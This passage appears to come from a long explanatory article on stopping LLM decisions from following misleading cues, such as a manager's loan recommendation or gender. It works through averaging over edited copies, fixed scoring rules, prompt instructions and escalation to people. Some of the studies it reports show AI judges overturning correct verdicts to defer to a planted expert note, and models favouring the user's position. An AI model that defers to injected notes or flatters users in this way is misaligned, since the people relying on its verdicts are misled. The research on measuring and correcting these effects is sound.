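Suppose the manager recommends 95% of the applicants who will repay and 5% of those who won't. In Matton and colleagues' set-up, a model that has learned this pattern perfectly shifts its log-odds by a fixed amount for each recommendation:

log-odds of m(τ(x, s)) = log-odds of P(Y = 1 | E) + λ(s)

λ(s) = log [P(S = s | Y = 1) ÷ P(S = s | Y = 0)]

λ is log (0.95 ÷ 0.05), or +2.94, when the manager recommends approval, and −2.94 when he recommends refusal. A recommendation to approve therefore multiplies the odds by 19, and a recommendation to refuse divides them by 19.

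Take an applicant whose evidence alone gives a 0.70 chance of repayment. The model's probability is 0.98 for the copy with approval and 0.11 for the copy with refusal, and the plain average is 0.54. To get back to 0.70, each copy needs a weight equal to how often the manager makes that recommendation for applicants with this evidence:

weight on approval = 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.68

weight on refusal = 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.32

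0.68 × 0.978 + 0.32 × 0.109 = 0.70

The table repeats the calculation for other applicants.

| Chance given the evidence alone | Copy with refusal | Copy with approval | Plain average | Optimal weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

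The plain average ranks the applicants correctly because stronger evidence raises the model's probability for both copies. Matton and colleagues prove that any fixed weights preserve this order. AUROC depends only on the order, so the plain average has the same AUROC as the optimal weights.

The probabilities themselves are wrong. An applicant with a 90% chance of repaying gets an estimate of 66%. This doesn't matter if the bank wants to fund its best 100 applicants, but if it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 60%, it will wrongly refuse the applicant with a 70% chance.

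### Three ways to set the weights

Neutral weighting puts all the weight on one supposedly neutral version of the cue. The most common case is masking, where that version omits the cue. By the formula above, neutral weighting gives the right probability only if λ is zero for the neutral version, which means that this version is equally common among good and bad applicants.

Uniform weighting is the plain average. It avoids having to find a neutral version but distorts the probabilities, as in the table.

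Model-based weighting tries to recover the optimal weights from the model itself. A language model assigns a probability to any text, which we can calculate by multiplying its probabilities for each successive token. If L is that probability, the weight on each copy is:

w_s(x) = L(τ(x, s)) ÷ Σ L(τ(x, s′)), summing over every recommendation s′

A model trained on text where good repayment records often appear with recommendations to approve should assign that combination a higher probability than the same record with a refusal. The weights are optimal if the model's text probabilities match its training data and the copies differ in probability only because of the cue, not because one reads more awkwardly. Like ConfLens, the method needs the model's token probabilities.

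Matton and colleagues use three checks to choose between model-based and uniform weights. None of the checks requires knowing the right answers, and if any one fails, they use uniform weights.

- Strength: the two recommendations that affect the model most must differ by at least 0.5 in average log-odds. With a weaker cue, the choice of weights hardly matters.
- Collapse: no recommendation may have a median weight above 0.8. If one copy nearly always gets most of the weight, the editor may be writing more natural text for it.
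- Alignment: the weight on the favorable recommendation should rise as the evidence gets stronger, as it does in the last column of the table. The rank correlation between the two must be at least 0.5.

The collapse check can reject correct weights. If most of the bank's applicants are almost certain to repay, the optimal weight on approval is above 0.8 for most files. Matton and colleagues recommend a higher threshold when one answer is much more common than the other.

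### Masking and averaging compared

The researchers tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. In one task, the models judged whether a solution to a math problem was correct, and the cue was a sentence such as "I think this solution is incorrect." In the other task, they judged from a biography whether someone was an attorney or a paralegal, and the cue was the person's gender. The cues were misleading in the main test data. For example, 95% of the correct solutions came with an opinion that they were incorrect.

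The comparison included Out-of-Context prompting, an earlier method from *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (Cotta and Maddison, 2024). The model rewrites the input to hide the cue, rewrites it again with a randomly chosen value of the cue, and answers. It repeats this a few times and takes a majority vote. In that paper's experiments, the method reduced bias in 23 of 27 combinations of task and model. It changed the F1 score by no more than 0.05 on average, though the largest loss was 0.10.

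The table shows results on the misleading test data for models without fine-tuning. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual share of positive cases, so lower is better.

| Method | Math: AUROC | Math: calibration error | Occupation: AUROC | Occupation: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.113 | 0.704 | 0.762 | 0.235 |
| Out-of-Context prompting | 0.552 | 0.242 | 0.777 | 0.214 |
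| Masking | 0.619 | 0.363 | 0.785 | 0.218 |
| Uniform average | 0.609 | 0.152 | 0.792 | 0.215 |
| Model-based average | 0.621 | 0.364 | 0.793 | 0.222 |

Without a remedy, the models ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one only 11.3% of the time, because they followed the misleading opinions. Uniform averaging raised that rate to 60.9% and increased accuracy from 27.8% to 56.5%. Both averaged results are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Averaging removed the opinions' influence, but the models were still weak at grading mathematics.

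Masking ranked the solutions about as well as averaging, but its calibration error was more than twice as large. Some of averaging's advantage comes from moving probabilities toward 50%. If a model is almost certain that a solution is right with one opinion and wrong with another, the average is near 50%. Because half of the solutions were correct, always answering 50% would have given a calibration error of zero. It would also have beaten both methods on cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes. Uniform averaging scored 0.825 and masking 2.939, where lower is better, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.693. None of the methods produced probabilities that a user should rely on for this task.

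Matton and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on data in which the cue strongly predicted the answer, then tested them on data with the link reversed. Masking was sometimes better calibrated than uniform averaging in this test. On the occupation task, when the models had learned to predict the biographies as well as the answers, masking had a calibration error of 0.079, compared with 0.176 for uniform averaging. Averaging with model-based weights had an error of 0.051 and an AUROC of 0.930. Fine-tuning on data in which gender was unrelated to occupation gave an error of 0.067 and an AUROC of 0.938, so weighted averaging nearly matched a remedy that requires labeled data and retraining.

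When the models had learned to predict only the answers, their text probabilities no longer reflected the training data. The AUROC of model-based weighting fell to 0.814, while uniform averaging reached 0.945. The three checks selected the uniform weights in this case and the model-based weights in the other, without information about how the models had been trained.

The math task shows how hard it is to find a neutral cue. In the fine-tuning data, the neutral-sounding "I'm unsure whether this solution is correct" accompanied 47.5% of the correct solutions and 2.5% of the incorrect ones, so its λ was +2.94, the same as for "I think this solution is correct." Using it as the neutral version gave a calibration error of about 0.45.

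It also distorted the uniform average, since two of the three sentences now pointed toward "correct." In the idealized set-up, a uniform average over these three would accept any solution with more than about a 13% chance of being correct. This probably explains why uniform averaging ranked these models' answers fairly well (0.700) but was only 52% accurate.

### What the editor changes

The guarantees also depend on an editor that changes only the cue. For the math task, a simple program could swap one sentence for another. For the biographies, Claude Opus changed names, pronouns and titles, Claude Sonnet judged each rewrite, and automatic checks tested for leftover gender markers and large changes in length. Results barely depended on which gender the editor started from. With uniform weights and models fine-tuned on whole texts, the AUROC was 0.912–0.913 whether gender was misleading,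 uninformative or helpful in the test data.

However, the researchers kept only the paralegal biographies that the editor could turn into male, female and neutral versions. The results therefore don't show what happens when the editor can't produce all three versions, and a bank would still have to decide on those files.

Some cues also contain evidence. If the manager writes "I would approve this one, as he paid off his car loan early," deleting the sentence removes a fact about repayment. Reversing only the recommendation keeps the fact but produces a strange sentence, which may itself affect the model.

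*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) uses a stricter filter for edits of this kind. Two judge models compare the versions without being told which attribute should have changed. The researchers accept an edit only if both judges find that the intended attribute changed, the evidence did not, and the text is still fluent.

The proof that averaging puts applicants in the right order assumes a perfect editor. It also assumes that the manager's recommendation is unrelated to the evidence among applicants who will repay, and likewise among those who won't. A real manager reads the repayment record, so his recommendation may add nothing when the record is clear and a lot when it is vague. λ then differs from file to file, and a plain average can put applicants in the wrong order. In the math tests, this second assumption held by design because the researchers assigned the opinions at random once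 they knew whether a solution was correct.

### Throwing away a useful cue

In the worked example, 0.98 and 0.11 are the correct chances of repayment, given both the evidence and the manager's recommendation, at a branch where his recommendations are as reliable as they have been. CTTA replaces them with 0.70 because it is designed for a branch where his recommendations might mean something else. If the bank knows that their meaning hasn't changed, and has no rule against using them, averaging makes its decisions worse.

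In Matton and colleagues' results, uniform averaging lowered the AUROC of the models without fine-tuning from 0.948 to 0.609 when the users' opinions were usually right. When the opinions were unrelated to the right answer, it raised the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.609.

We can use these results to estimate how accurate users' opinions must be before averaging over them hurts. In this design, AUROC is a quadratic function of the share of incorrect solutions that users call incorrect, so the three results without a remedy determine the curve. Models without a remedy exceed the 0.609 AUROC achieved with averaging once users call more than about 57% of the wrong solutions incorrect, and fewer than about 43% of the right ones. Averaging therefore helps here only if the opinions are misleading or almost uninformative.

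This low threshold partly reflects how badly these models grade mathematics, since a model with little ability has more to gain from other people's opinions. The loss was much smaller on occupations, where the models were better. When gender was a helpful guide, averaging lowered the AUROC from 0.814 to 0.792. A bank has to accept the loss in performance where the law forbids the use of a cue.

### Letting a fixed rule decide

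Another remedy is to have the model only fill in a short form and let a fixed rule make the decision, as in the structured version of ICE-Guard, the test of names, credentials and wording. In Basu and Chakraborty's form for loans, the model rates credit as good, fair or poor, employment as stable or unstable, and debt relative to income as low, medium or high, and describes the purpose of the loan. The rule gives 2 points for good credit, 1 for stable employment and 1 for low debt, and approves any application with at least 2 points. The form has no space for the applicant's name or the manager's opinion, so they can affect the decision only by changing a rating.

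| Model | Flip rate when the model decides | Flip rate when the rule decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.7% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.7% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.7% | 6.2% |

The flip rate fell for seven of the nine models. Basu and Chakraborty attribute GPT-5.2's increase to inconsistent ratings, but it could also be chance. The 3.7% comes from 300 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2.1% and 6.4%. The decreases are also hard to interpret, because ICE-Guard's control edits had flipped about 5% of decisions. A form with two or three options per question may make a model's answers more consistent in general, and the paper reports no separate flip rate for control edits under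 the fixed rules.

The results differed widely between domains, which the averages don't show. In hiring, changing the credentials flipped 10.9% of decisions when the models decided and none when the rule did. In finance, the rate fell from 22.6% to 10.3%. In education, it rose from 0.9% to 12.2%, and the rate for changes in wording rose from 0.0% to 16.3%. Two of the models were not in the structured test, but their absence cannot explain increases this large.

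One likely reason is that the education form requires a judgment about how well an applicant fits the program. A fixed rule can also magnify a small change. If a loan applicant has fair credit, a stable job and low debt, moving the debt rating from "low" to "medium" changes the decision under the rule, whereas a model deciding without the rule might treat the two levels almost alike. Basu and Chakraborty recommend fixed rules where the criteria are objective. They also rewrote Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions to stop the remaining leaks, but this reduced the flips only from 5 to 4 in 300.

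The model can also misread the file. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) suggests making the model support each fact with an exact quotation, which a program then looks for in the document. This catches invented facts but not a poor judgment about whether a debt is "low." *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) proposes a looser method in which one model call extracts the relevant facts with their sources and a separate call makes the decision. The paper does not test this method, and it warns that the first step could omit or distort facts.

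A stable decision can be wrong even when the ratings are perfect. Under Basu and Chakraborty's loan rule, an applicant with poor credit, a stable job and low debt scores 2 points and gets the loan, because the rule treats poor credit the same as fair credit. A test of flip rates would not catch this mistake. To find out whether the rule decides better than the model, the bank would have to test both on loans whose outcomes it knows.

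## Whether instructions stop a model from using a cue

The bank could also leave its files unedited and add a sentence to the prompt, such as "Give no weight to the branch manager's recommendation." This takes little effort and needs no editor, second copy of the model or access to token probabilities. It also keeps facts that deletion would lose, such as the manager's remark that an applicant paid off a car loan early. But the cue stays in the input, so the method works only if the model can follow the instruction.

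### Telling models to favor common diagnoses

Some of the best results for instructions come from Nadkarni and Omar, who measured how one added detail, such as a trip, affects a diagnosis. They ran all 100 cases under three instructions. The neutral instruction was to give the single most probable diagnosis. The base-rate instruction was to prioritize common causes and treat travel, occupation, family history and similar details as "non-decisive unless they materially change the probability." The rare-danger instruction was to avoid missing rare or serious diagnoses and give such details substantial weight.

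The table shows how often models chose the diagnosis that the added detail suggests.

| Models | Instruction | Without the detail | With the detail | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of 20 | Neutral | 23.1% | 57.9% | 34.8 points | 0.94 |
| Panel of 20 | Base-rate | 16.7% | 35.1% | 18.4 | 0.58 |
| Panel of 20 | Rare-danger | 48.1% | 75.1% | 27.0 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Neutral | 21.6% | 50.8% | 29.2 | 0.81 |
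| Claude Opus 4.8 | Base-rate | 13.8% | 20.0% | 6.2 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Rare-danger | 36.2% | 66.5% | 30.3 | 0.78 |

The last column, calculated from the pooled rates, uses a measure from signal detection theory. This theory separates how well someone tells two situations apart from how readily they give a particular answer. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusals. If H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, then:

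d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means the model's refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones better. A lower c means the model refuses more of both.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with eight types of system prompt. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering, but the type of prompt had a much smaller and less consistent effect on d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes unsafe requests from safe ones. Counting only refused unsafe requests would therefore have made a general shift toward refusing look like better judgment.

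In the medical cases, H is how often the model chooses the suggested diagnosis with the added detail and F is how often it does so without it, so d′ measures how strongly the detail sways the model. The base-rate instruction did reduce the detail's influence. The panel chose the suggested diagnosis 22.8 percentage points less often when the detail was present and 6.4 points less often when it was absent. For Claude Opus 4.8, most of the detail's effect disappeared, and accuracy with the detail rose from 46.2% to 75.0%, about the same as without the detail (74.8%).

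The rare-danger instruction had a different effect. The panel chose the suggested diagnosis 17.2 points more often with the detail (75.1%, up from 57.9%) and 25.0 points more often without it. Although the instruction told models to give such details more weight, it mainly made them favor rare diseases whether or not a detail pointed to one. The rise in cases with the detail, taken alone, could therefore be mistaken for greater sensitivity to the cue.

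The benefit of the base-rate instruction is less certain than its effect on the cue. In all 100 cases, the intended answer is the more common diagnosis and the diagnosis suggested by the cue is wrong. A model that always chose the most common disease would get every case right, so the test cannot show whether the instruction also makes models dismiss a detail that should change the diagnosis. The rare-danger instruction left out the request for the most probable diagnosis, so the panel's 18.9% accuracy with the cue is partly due to models answering a different question.

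### Telling a model to decide as if it did not know

Under a counterfactual instruction, the model has to work out what it would have decided without the cue, which is harder than treating the cue with caution. Christian and Mazor could check its answer against the one it gave to the same scenario without race and gender. The table shows the average distance between the two answers, in log-odds.

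| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

All three instructions moved the models' answers further from those they gave when the cue was actually withheld, and the counterfactual instruction moved them furthest. The instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, although both models still favored Black applicants under all three. The instructions would therefore seem partly successful if judged by group averages alone.

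Much of the extra distance arose because the counterfactual instruction made the models much more likely to say yes in general, especially where they would have said no without knowing race and gender. A large distance in log-odds also may not change a decision, because a model that moves from fairly sure to almost certain gives the same answer. But some changes reversed the model's preference. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 had favored men by 0.67 on average, but it favored women by 1.95 under the counterfactual instruction.

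An instruction also caused overcorrection in disputes between the user and someone else. GPT-4.1's preference for a position was 9.34 higher in log-odds when the position belonged to the user. Telling it not to be sycophantic turned this into a bias of 5.94 against the user. Showing it the answer of a fresh copy that had not seen the cue brought its decisions closer to those it made without the cue, because it no longer had to estimate how far to adjust.

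### Instructions on paired scenarios

Li and colleagues tested four instructions on CORE-100, in which a hidden requirement applies in one version of each scenario (Active) but not the other (Removed). Three were general advice: think step by step, list the conditions the goal requires, or break the goal into steps or resources. The fourth told the model to imagine that the most salient resource or place was unavailable and to check whether its answer would still achieve the goal.

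The researchers planned twelve comparisons in advance, testing each of the three general instructions on four models. Only one showed a gain in selectivity (the Active rate minus the Removed rate) that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.041. Six of the twelve estimates were negative.

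DeepSeek R1's results also show how one-sided scoring can make a useless instruction look effective. The table gives the change in how often the model chose the action the requirement calls for. An increase means fewer errors on the Active versions but more on the Removed ones.

| Instruction | Active | Removed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | +0.017 | +0.013 | +0.004 |
| List necessary conditions | +0.026 | +0.036 | −0.010 |
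| Break the goal into steps | +0.033 | −0.009 | +0.041 |
| Imagine the resource unavailable | −0.003 | +0.308 | −0.311 |

The Active versions alone would suggest that all three general instructions help, since the 95% interval for each gain lies above zero. The Removed versions show that listing conditions mostly made the model find requirements even where there were none. The fourth instruction cut selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53 but left the Active score almost unchanged, so a test with only the Active versions would have missed the damage.

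The model may have answered the imagined situation instead of the real one. The effect was not general, since GPT-OSS-120B lost 0.07 and neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Opus 4.6 changed clearly. The instruction also removes a resource or place, whereas the usual counterfactual instruction removes the cue. Asking models to imagine that the car wash was far away might have had a different effect.

An overall score can hide the same problem. On HOB, the researchers' larger set of prompts, the instruction to list conditions raised the share of prompts that Llama 4 Scout answered correctly in all ten runs from 51.2% to 57.8%. The whole gain came from prompts with the hidden requirement removed. On prompts that kept the requirement, which the instruction was supposed to help with, the share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

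GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of HOB prompt and gained 9 points overall, but the same instruction appeared to lower its selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.044. Li and colleagues cannot say which difference between the tests explains the opposite results. One possible explanation is that HOB's score depends on consistency. A model that is right in 90% of runs on every prompt gets all ten runs right only 35% of the time, so an instruction that only makes its answers more consistent can raise the score a lot.

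### Harmful and helpful flips

An instruction to ignore a cue also discards any useful information the cue carries. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) measured both this loss and the instruction's benefit in *Grounded but Not Immune*, a study of AI judges that decide whether another agent completed a task, such as moving records into a new database. The judges could run code, query the database and inspect files before deciding.

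The researchers ran each judge three times and took the majority verdict. They then ran it three more times with a note saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. Following the note was a harmful flip if the judge's original verdict was right and a helpful flip if it was wrong. Across four judges and five sets of tasks, the note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts. In most of the Claude judges' harmful flips, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the note.

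Brown and colleagues tried four remedies with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. A one-line guard instruction warned the judge that any earlier review might be unreliable and told it to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. A checklist required specific evidence for each criterion. Learned guidance gave the judge a short set of rules drawn from its past runs. A second pass reviewed "fail" verdicts and overturned those that cited no specific failure.

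| Remedy | Harmful flips, before → after | Helpful flips, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Guard instruction | 18% → 5% | 30% → 12% |
| Evidence checklist | 18% → 16% | 30% → 19% |
| Learned guidance | 18% → 8% | 30% → 13% |
| Second pass | 18% → 16% | 30% → 29% |

The guard instruction reduced both harmful and helpful flips the most. Brown and colleagues stress that it lowered the helpful-flip rate more (18 percentage points against 13), but the two rates have different denominators. Harmful flips are counted as a share of the judge's correct verdicts and helpful flips as a share of its wrong ones, so an accurate judge has many more chances to make a harmful flip.

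Whether the guard improves decisions therefore depends on how accurate the judge and the reviewer are. Let a be the judge's accuracy without a note and q the reviewer's. If their errors are unrelated, and notes that agree with the judge change nothing, the guard helps when:

13 × a × (1 − q) > 18 × (1 − a) × q

For a judge that is right 80% of the time, the guard improves the verdicts if the reviewer is right less than about 74% of the time. If the reviewer is right more often than that, the guard makes the verdicts worse.

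This calculation assumes that the flip rates would stay the same with real reviewers, but they might change because the judge could check a more detailed note. According to Brown and colleagues, about a third of the helpful flips came from better investigation, and the rest did not reflect a real improvement in the judge's work. They also consider the results for the guard and the learned guidance optimistic, because they wrote both knowing which kind of cue the judge would face.

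### A general warning about outside information

The bank may not know which cue to name, so it might prefer a general warning. *Reading Too Much into Context* tests one in a study of passive exposure, in which a model encounters text during a task but isn't asked to follow it. In one of 24 everyday choices, an arts center must decide whether to try a new way of folding cards on ten sets first or use it for all eighty. Before the question, the model reads a report about unrelated industrial workshops where new procedures either failed late in a run or stayed reliable.

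GPT-5.6 Sol made the less cautious choice 50.5% of the time without one of these reports and 0.5% of the time after reports of failure. Some change may be reasonable, since a record of new procedures failing is weak evidence about new procedures in general. But the reports include a warning that they give no information about conditions elsewhere, which makes such a large change hard to justify.

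The researchers then told five open models, "When using external information, evaluate it critically." The table shows how often these models made the less cautious choice.

| | No report | Report of failures | Report of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 42.7% | 28.6% | 64.2% |
| With the warning | 34.2% | 25.4% | 57.1% |

The effect of reading about failures, measured against the column without a report, shrank from 14.1 to 8.9 points, or by about 37%. This reduction could be due to chance (p = 0.067 after correction for multiple tests). The effect of reading about reliability did not shrink.

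Most of the warning's apparent protection came from a change in the decisions made without any report. These became 8.5 points more cautious, even though there was no outside information to evaluate. Decisions after reports of failure became only 3.2 points more cautious, so the gap narrowed mainly because the no-report baseline shifted. The researchers call this "baseline-induced pseudo-robustness." Comparing decisions after the two kinds of report avoids this problem. Those decisions differed by 35.6 points without the warning and 31.7 points with it, a reduction of only 11%.

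A reminder to "remain objective" worked slightly better with real Reddit opinions on topics such as renting or buying a home. It reduced the gap between the effects of opposing opinions by 15–20%, depending on the topic.

None of these choices has a correct answer, so the results cannot show whether the warnings improved decisions. Another of the study's tasks did have a correct answer, because models had to choose the cheapest product that met a list of requirements. Reviews of irrelevant features such as packaging raised the rate of wrong choices from 9.1% to 19.9%. Criticizing the wrong product made models favor it almost as much as praising it did, so the effect depended mostly on which product the reviews mentioned. The researchers did not test the warnings on this task, where they could have measured whether the warnings reduced wrong choices.

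### Why the results differ

The two instructions that worked best, the base-rate instruction and the guard, named the kind of cue the model would meet. The advice that did little on CORE-100 and the warning about outside information were general. But naming the cue is not enough. Christian and Mazor's instructions named race and gender, and they moved the answers further from the blind ones. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) showed AI graders a random earlier score below the pass mark, and seven of eight models gave lower scores on average. Warning the grader to disregard this information did not reduce the effect in the numerical test where they tried it, but it improved accuracy on a set of real industry decisions.

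A second difference is that the base-rate instruction specified what to use in place of the cue, whereas "Ignore the applicant's race" leaves the model to estimate how much race had been affecting its answer. Using base rates also led to the right answer, since the common diagnosis was always correct.

The effect of instructions also depends on the task. In *CogBias* (2026), prompts meant to reduce bias lowered accuracy by 4.4% on tests of judgment biases and raised it by 5.9% on tests of social biases. The models in CORE-100 also had less room to improve, because three of the four already chose the required action in more than 90% of Active answers.

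The studies measured success differently. The medical study counted how often models chose an answer that was always wrong, while CORE-100 penalized overcorrection. Christian and Mazor compared each answer with a blind one. An instruction that made a model dismiss every unusual detail would do very well on the first measure but could fail the other two.

A single trial could separate these explanations. The bank could take files that its policy clearly decides and make six versions of each, pairing a good or bad repayment record with a note recommending approval, a note recommending refusal, or no note. The model would decide every version several times under each of four conditions: no instruction, a general warning, an instruction that names the manager's note, and an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The irrelevant sentence would show how much adding any text changes the answers.

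An instruction would pass if it reduced the effect of reversing the note without making the model less responsive to the repayment record or less accurate on files with no note. The model's results on files with neither a note nor an instruction would show how well deleting the note works. Adding a second cue that no instruction mentions, such as a prestigious employer, would test whether an instruction also reduces the effect of cues it doesn't name. The bank would need past loans with known outcomes, from branches where the manager's advice was good and branches where it was poor, to learn whether ignoring him improves the bank's lending.

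## When conflicting cases should go to a person

Editing the file or adding an instruction still leaves the decision with the model. The bank could instead let the model decide the clear files and send the doubtful ones to a loan officer. The officer's time costs money, so this is worthwhile only for some files.

### The escalation threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for choosing which files should go to a person. Let p be the chance that the model's decision is right, r the cost of a review and w the cost of a wrong decision. A right decision costs nothing.

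expected cost of acting = (1 − p) × w

cost of escalating = r

Escalating is cheaper when r < (1 − p) × w. Dividing by w and rearranging gives:

escalate when p < 1 − r/w

If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75%. If it costs 20 times as much, the threshold is 95%.

This derivation assumes that the reviewer is always right. That holds in the study, which defines the right answer as what the person would have chosen, but a loan officer can misjudge an applicant. If officers are wrong with probability e, escalating costs r + e × w, and the rule becomes:

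escalate when p < 1 − r/w − e

If a wrong decision costs four times as much as a review and officers are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold drops from 75% to 65%. A review is worth its cost only if the officer is more accurate than the model by at least r/w, which is 25 percentage points here.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) also allows for reviewers' mistakes and gives the two kinds of error different costs. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank as much as 20 reviews and refusing a good applicant costs as much as 4. With perfect reviewers, the bank should escalate an approval when its chance of being wrong is above 5%, but a refusal only when that chance is above 25%. If the reviewers have time for only a fixed number of files, the bank should send them the files with the largest expected saving.

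### The thresholds that models use

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. The prompt usually stated how accurate a simple rule was for similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. After making a prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

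The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy. They call the accuracy at which this line crosses 50% the model's implicit threshold. That threshold is right if avoiding one error is worth 1 ÷ (1 − threshold) reviews, which is the number in the last column of the table.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
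| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that the line predicts mostly escalation even when the model is certain to be right. No costs could justify that, but the threshold comes from extending a straight line beyond the data, and several models' escalation rates did not fall steadily. The other thresholds are not mistakes, because the prompt gave no costs, but they show that a bank could greatly change its officers' workload by switching between two models from the same company.

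To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the accuracy figure from the prompt and found which stated accuracy had produced the same escalation rate. This estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). A model that overestimates its accuracy by 15 points and applies a 75% threshold will escalate only when its true accuracy is below 60%. The average can hide such errors. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one comment condition. The method is indirect, since a model might also escalate less simply because the prompt didn't mention accuracy.

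The next table shows how often two models made the right choice for four-to-one costs.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figure only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Also states the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| States the costs, with more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs helped Qwen little unless it could also reason at length. Fine-tuning worked better. After training on examples that read the accuracy from the prompt and calculated the expected cost, Qwen chose correctly 98–100% of the time, even on the film task, which it had not been trained on. But when the prompt gave no accuracy figure, the model made one up, typically 75–85%, and was right only 48–68% of the time at four-to-one costs. Fine-tuning had taught it the arithmetic, which the bank could do with one line of code, but not how to tell when its own predictions were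 wrong.

### Why a confident shortcut gets through

A rule based on the model's confidence fails if the model is just as confident when the shortcut gives the wrong answer as when it gives the right one. In the 1,000 invented loan files, the model that always follows the manager is right 90% of the time. If it also reports 90% confidence on every file, it is perfectly calibrated. But 90% is above the 75% threshold, so the bank never sends a file to a person and all 100 errors go through. To catch them, the bank needs a signal that differs between the files the model gets right and those it gets wrong. Rabanser (2025) argues more generally in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that better calibration alone cannot correct a model that ranks its cases badly.

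Confidence does work for some cues. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence-based escalation from start to finish, but sent the doubtful cases to a stronger model instead of a person. JEV, a cheap AI judge, picked the better of two answers, and GPT-6 decided the cases where JEV's confidence was low. On 1,610 new pairs, GPT-6 made 31% of the decisions, and the combined system was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the price.

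Reversing the order of the two answers changed JEV's choice on 95 pairs, and its confidence was 0.9 or higher on only 3 of them, so low confidence identified nearly all of the order effects. Confidence was worse at detecting JEV's errors when writing style favored the wrong answer, with an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.84 when the two answers had similar styles. A likely reason is that a weak cue changes only close decisions, where the model is already unsure, while a strong cue can make the model confident in the wrong answer.

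Asking a second model may not help, because models can share a shortcut. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases that JEV had confidently got wrong, and they repeated JEV's answer in 242 of their 252 verdicts. Some of this agreement may instead be due to faulty labels.

### Escalating the decisions that flip

The bank can use a counterfactual edit to decide which files go to a person, without relying on the model's confidence. It reverses the manager's recommendation, runs the model again and sends the file to a person if the decision changes.

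Suppose that the model's decision flips on 200 of 1,000 files, and that its original decision is right on 60% of those files and on 95% of the other 800. Each review counts as a loss of 1 and each error as a loss of 4.

acting on every file: (200 × 0.40 + 800 × 0.05) × 4 = 480

escalating the flips: 200 × 1 + 800 × 0.05 × 4 = 360

The saving of 120 assumes that the officers never make mistakes. If they are wrong on a share e of the flipped files, the total cost is 360 + 800e. When e is 15%, this equals the 480 the bank would pay without escalating. Officers who were wrong on 20% of these files would make half as many mistakes as the model, but escalating would still raise the bank's total cost to 520.

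Whether the trigger saves money also depends on how accurate the cue is. If a file flips because the model follows the manager, the original decision is right as often as the manager is right about such files. The model that always follows him flips on all 1,000 files, although it is right on 900. Escalating them all would cost 1,000, while acting on its original decisions would cost 400. A flip shows that the cue decided the case, but the decision may still be right. If the bank is not allowed to use the cue at all, it needs a remedy for every flipped file, and averaging over edited copies would be cheaper than a review.

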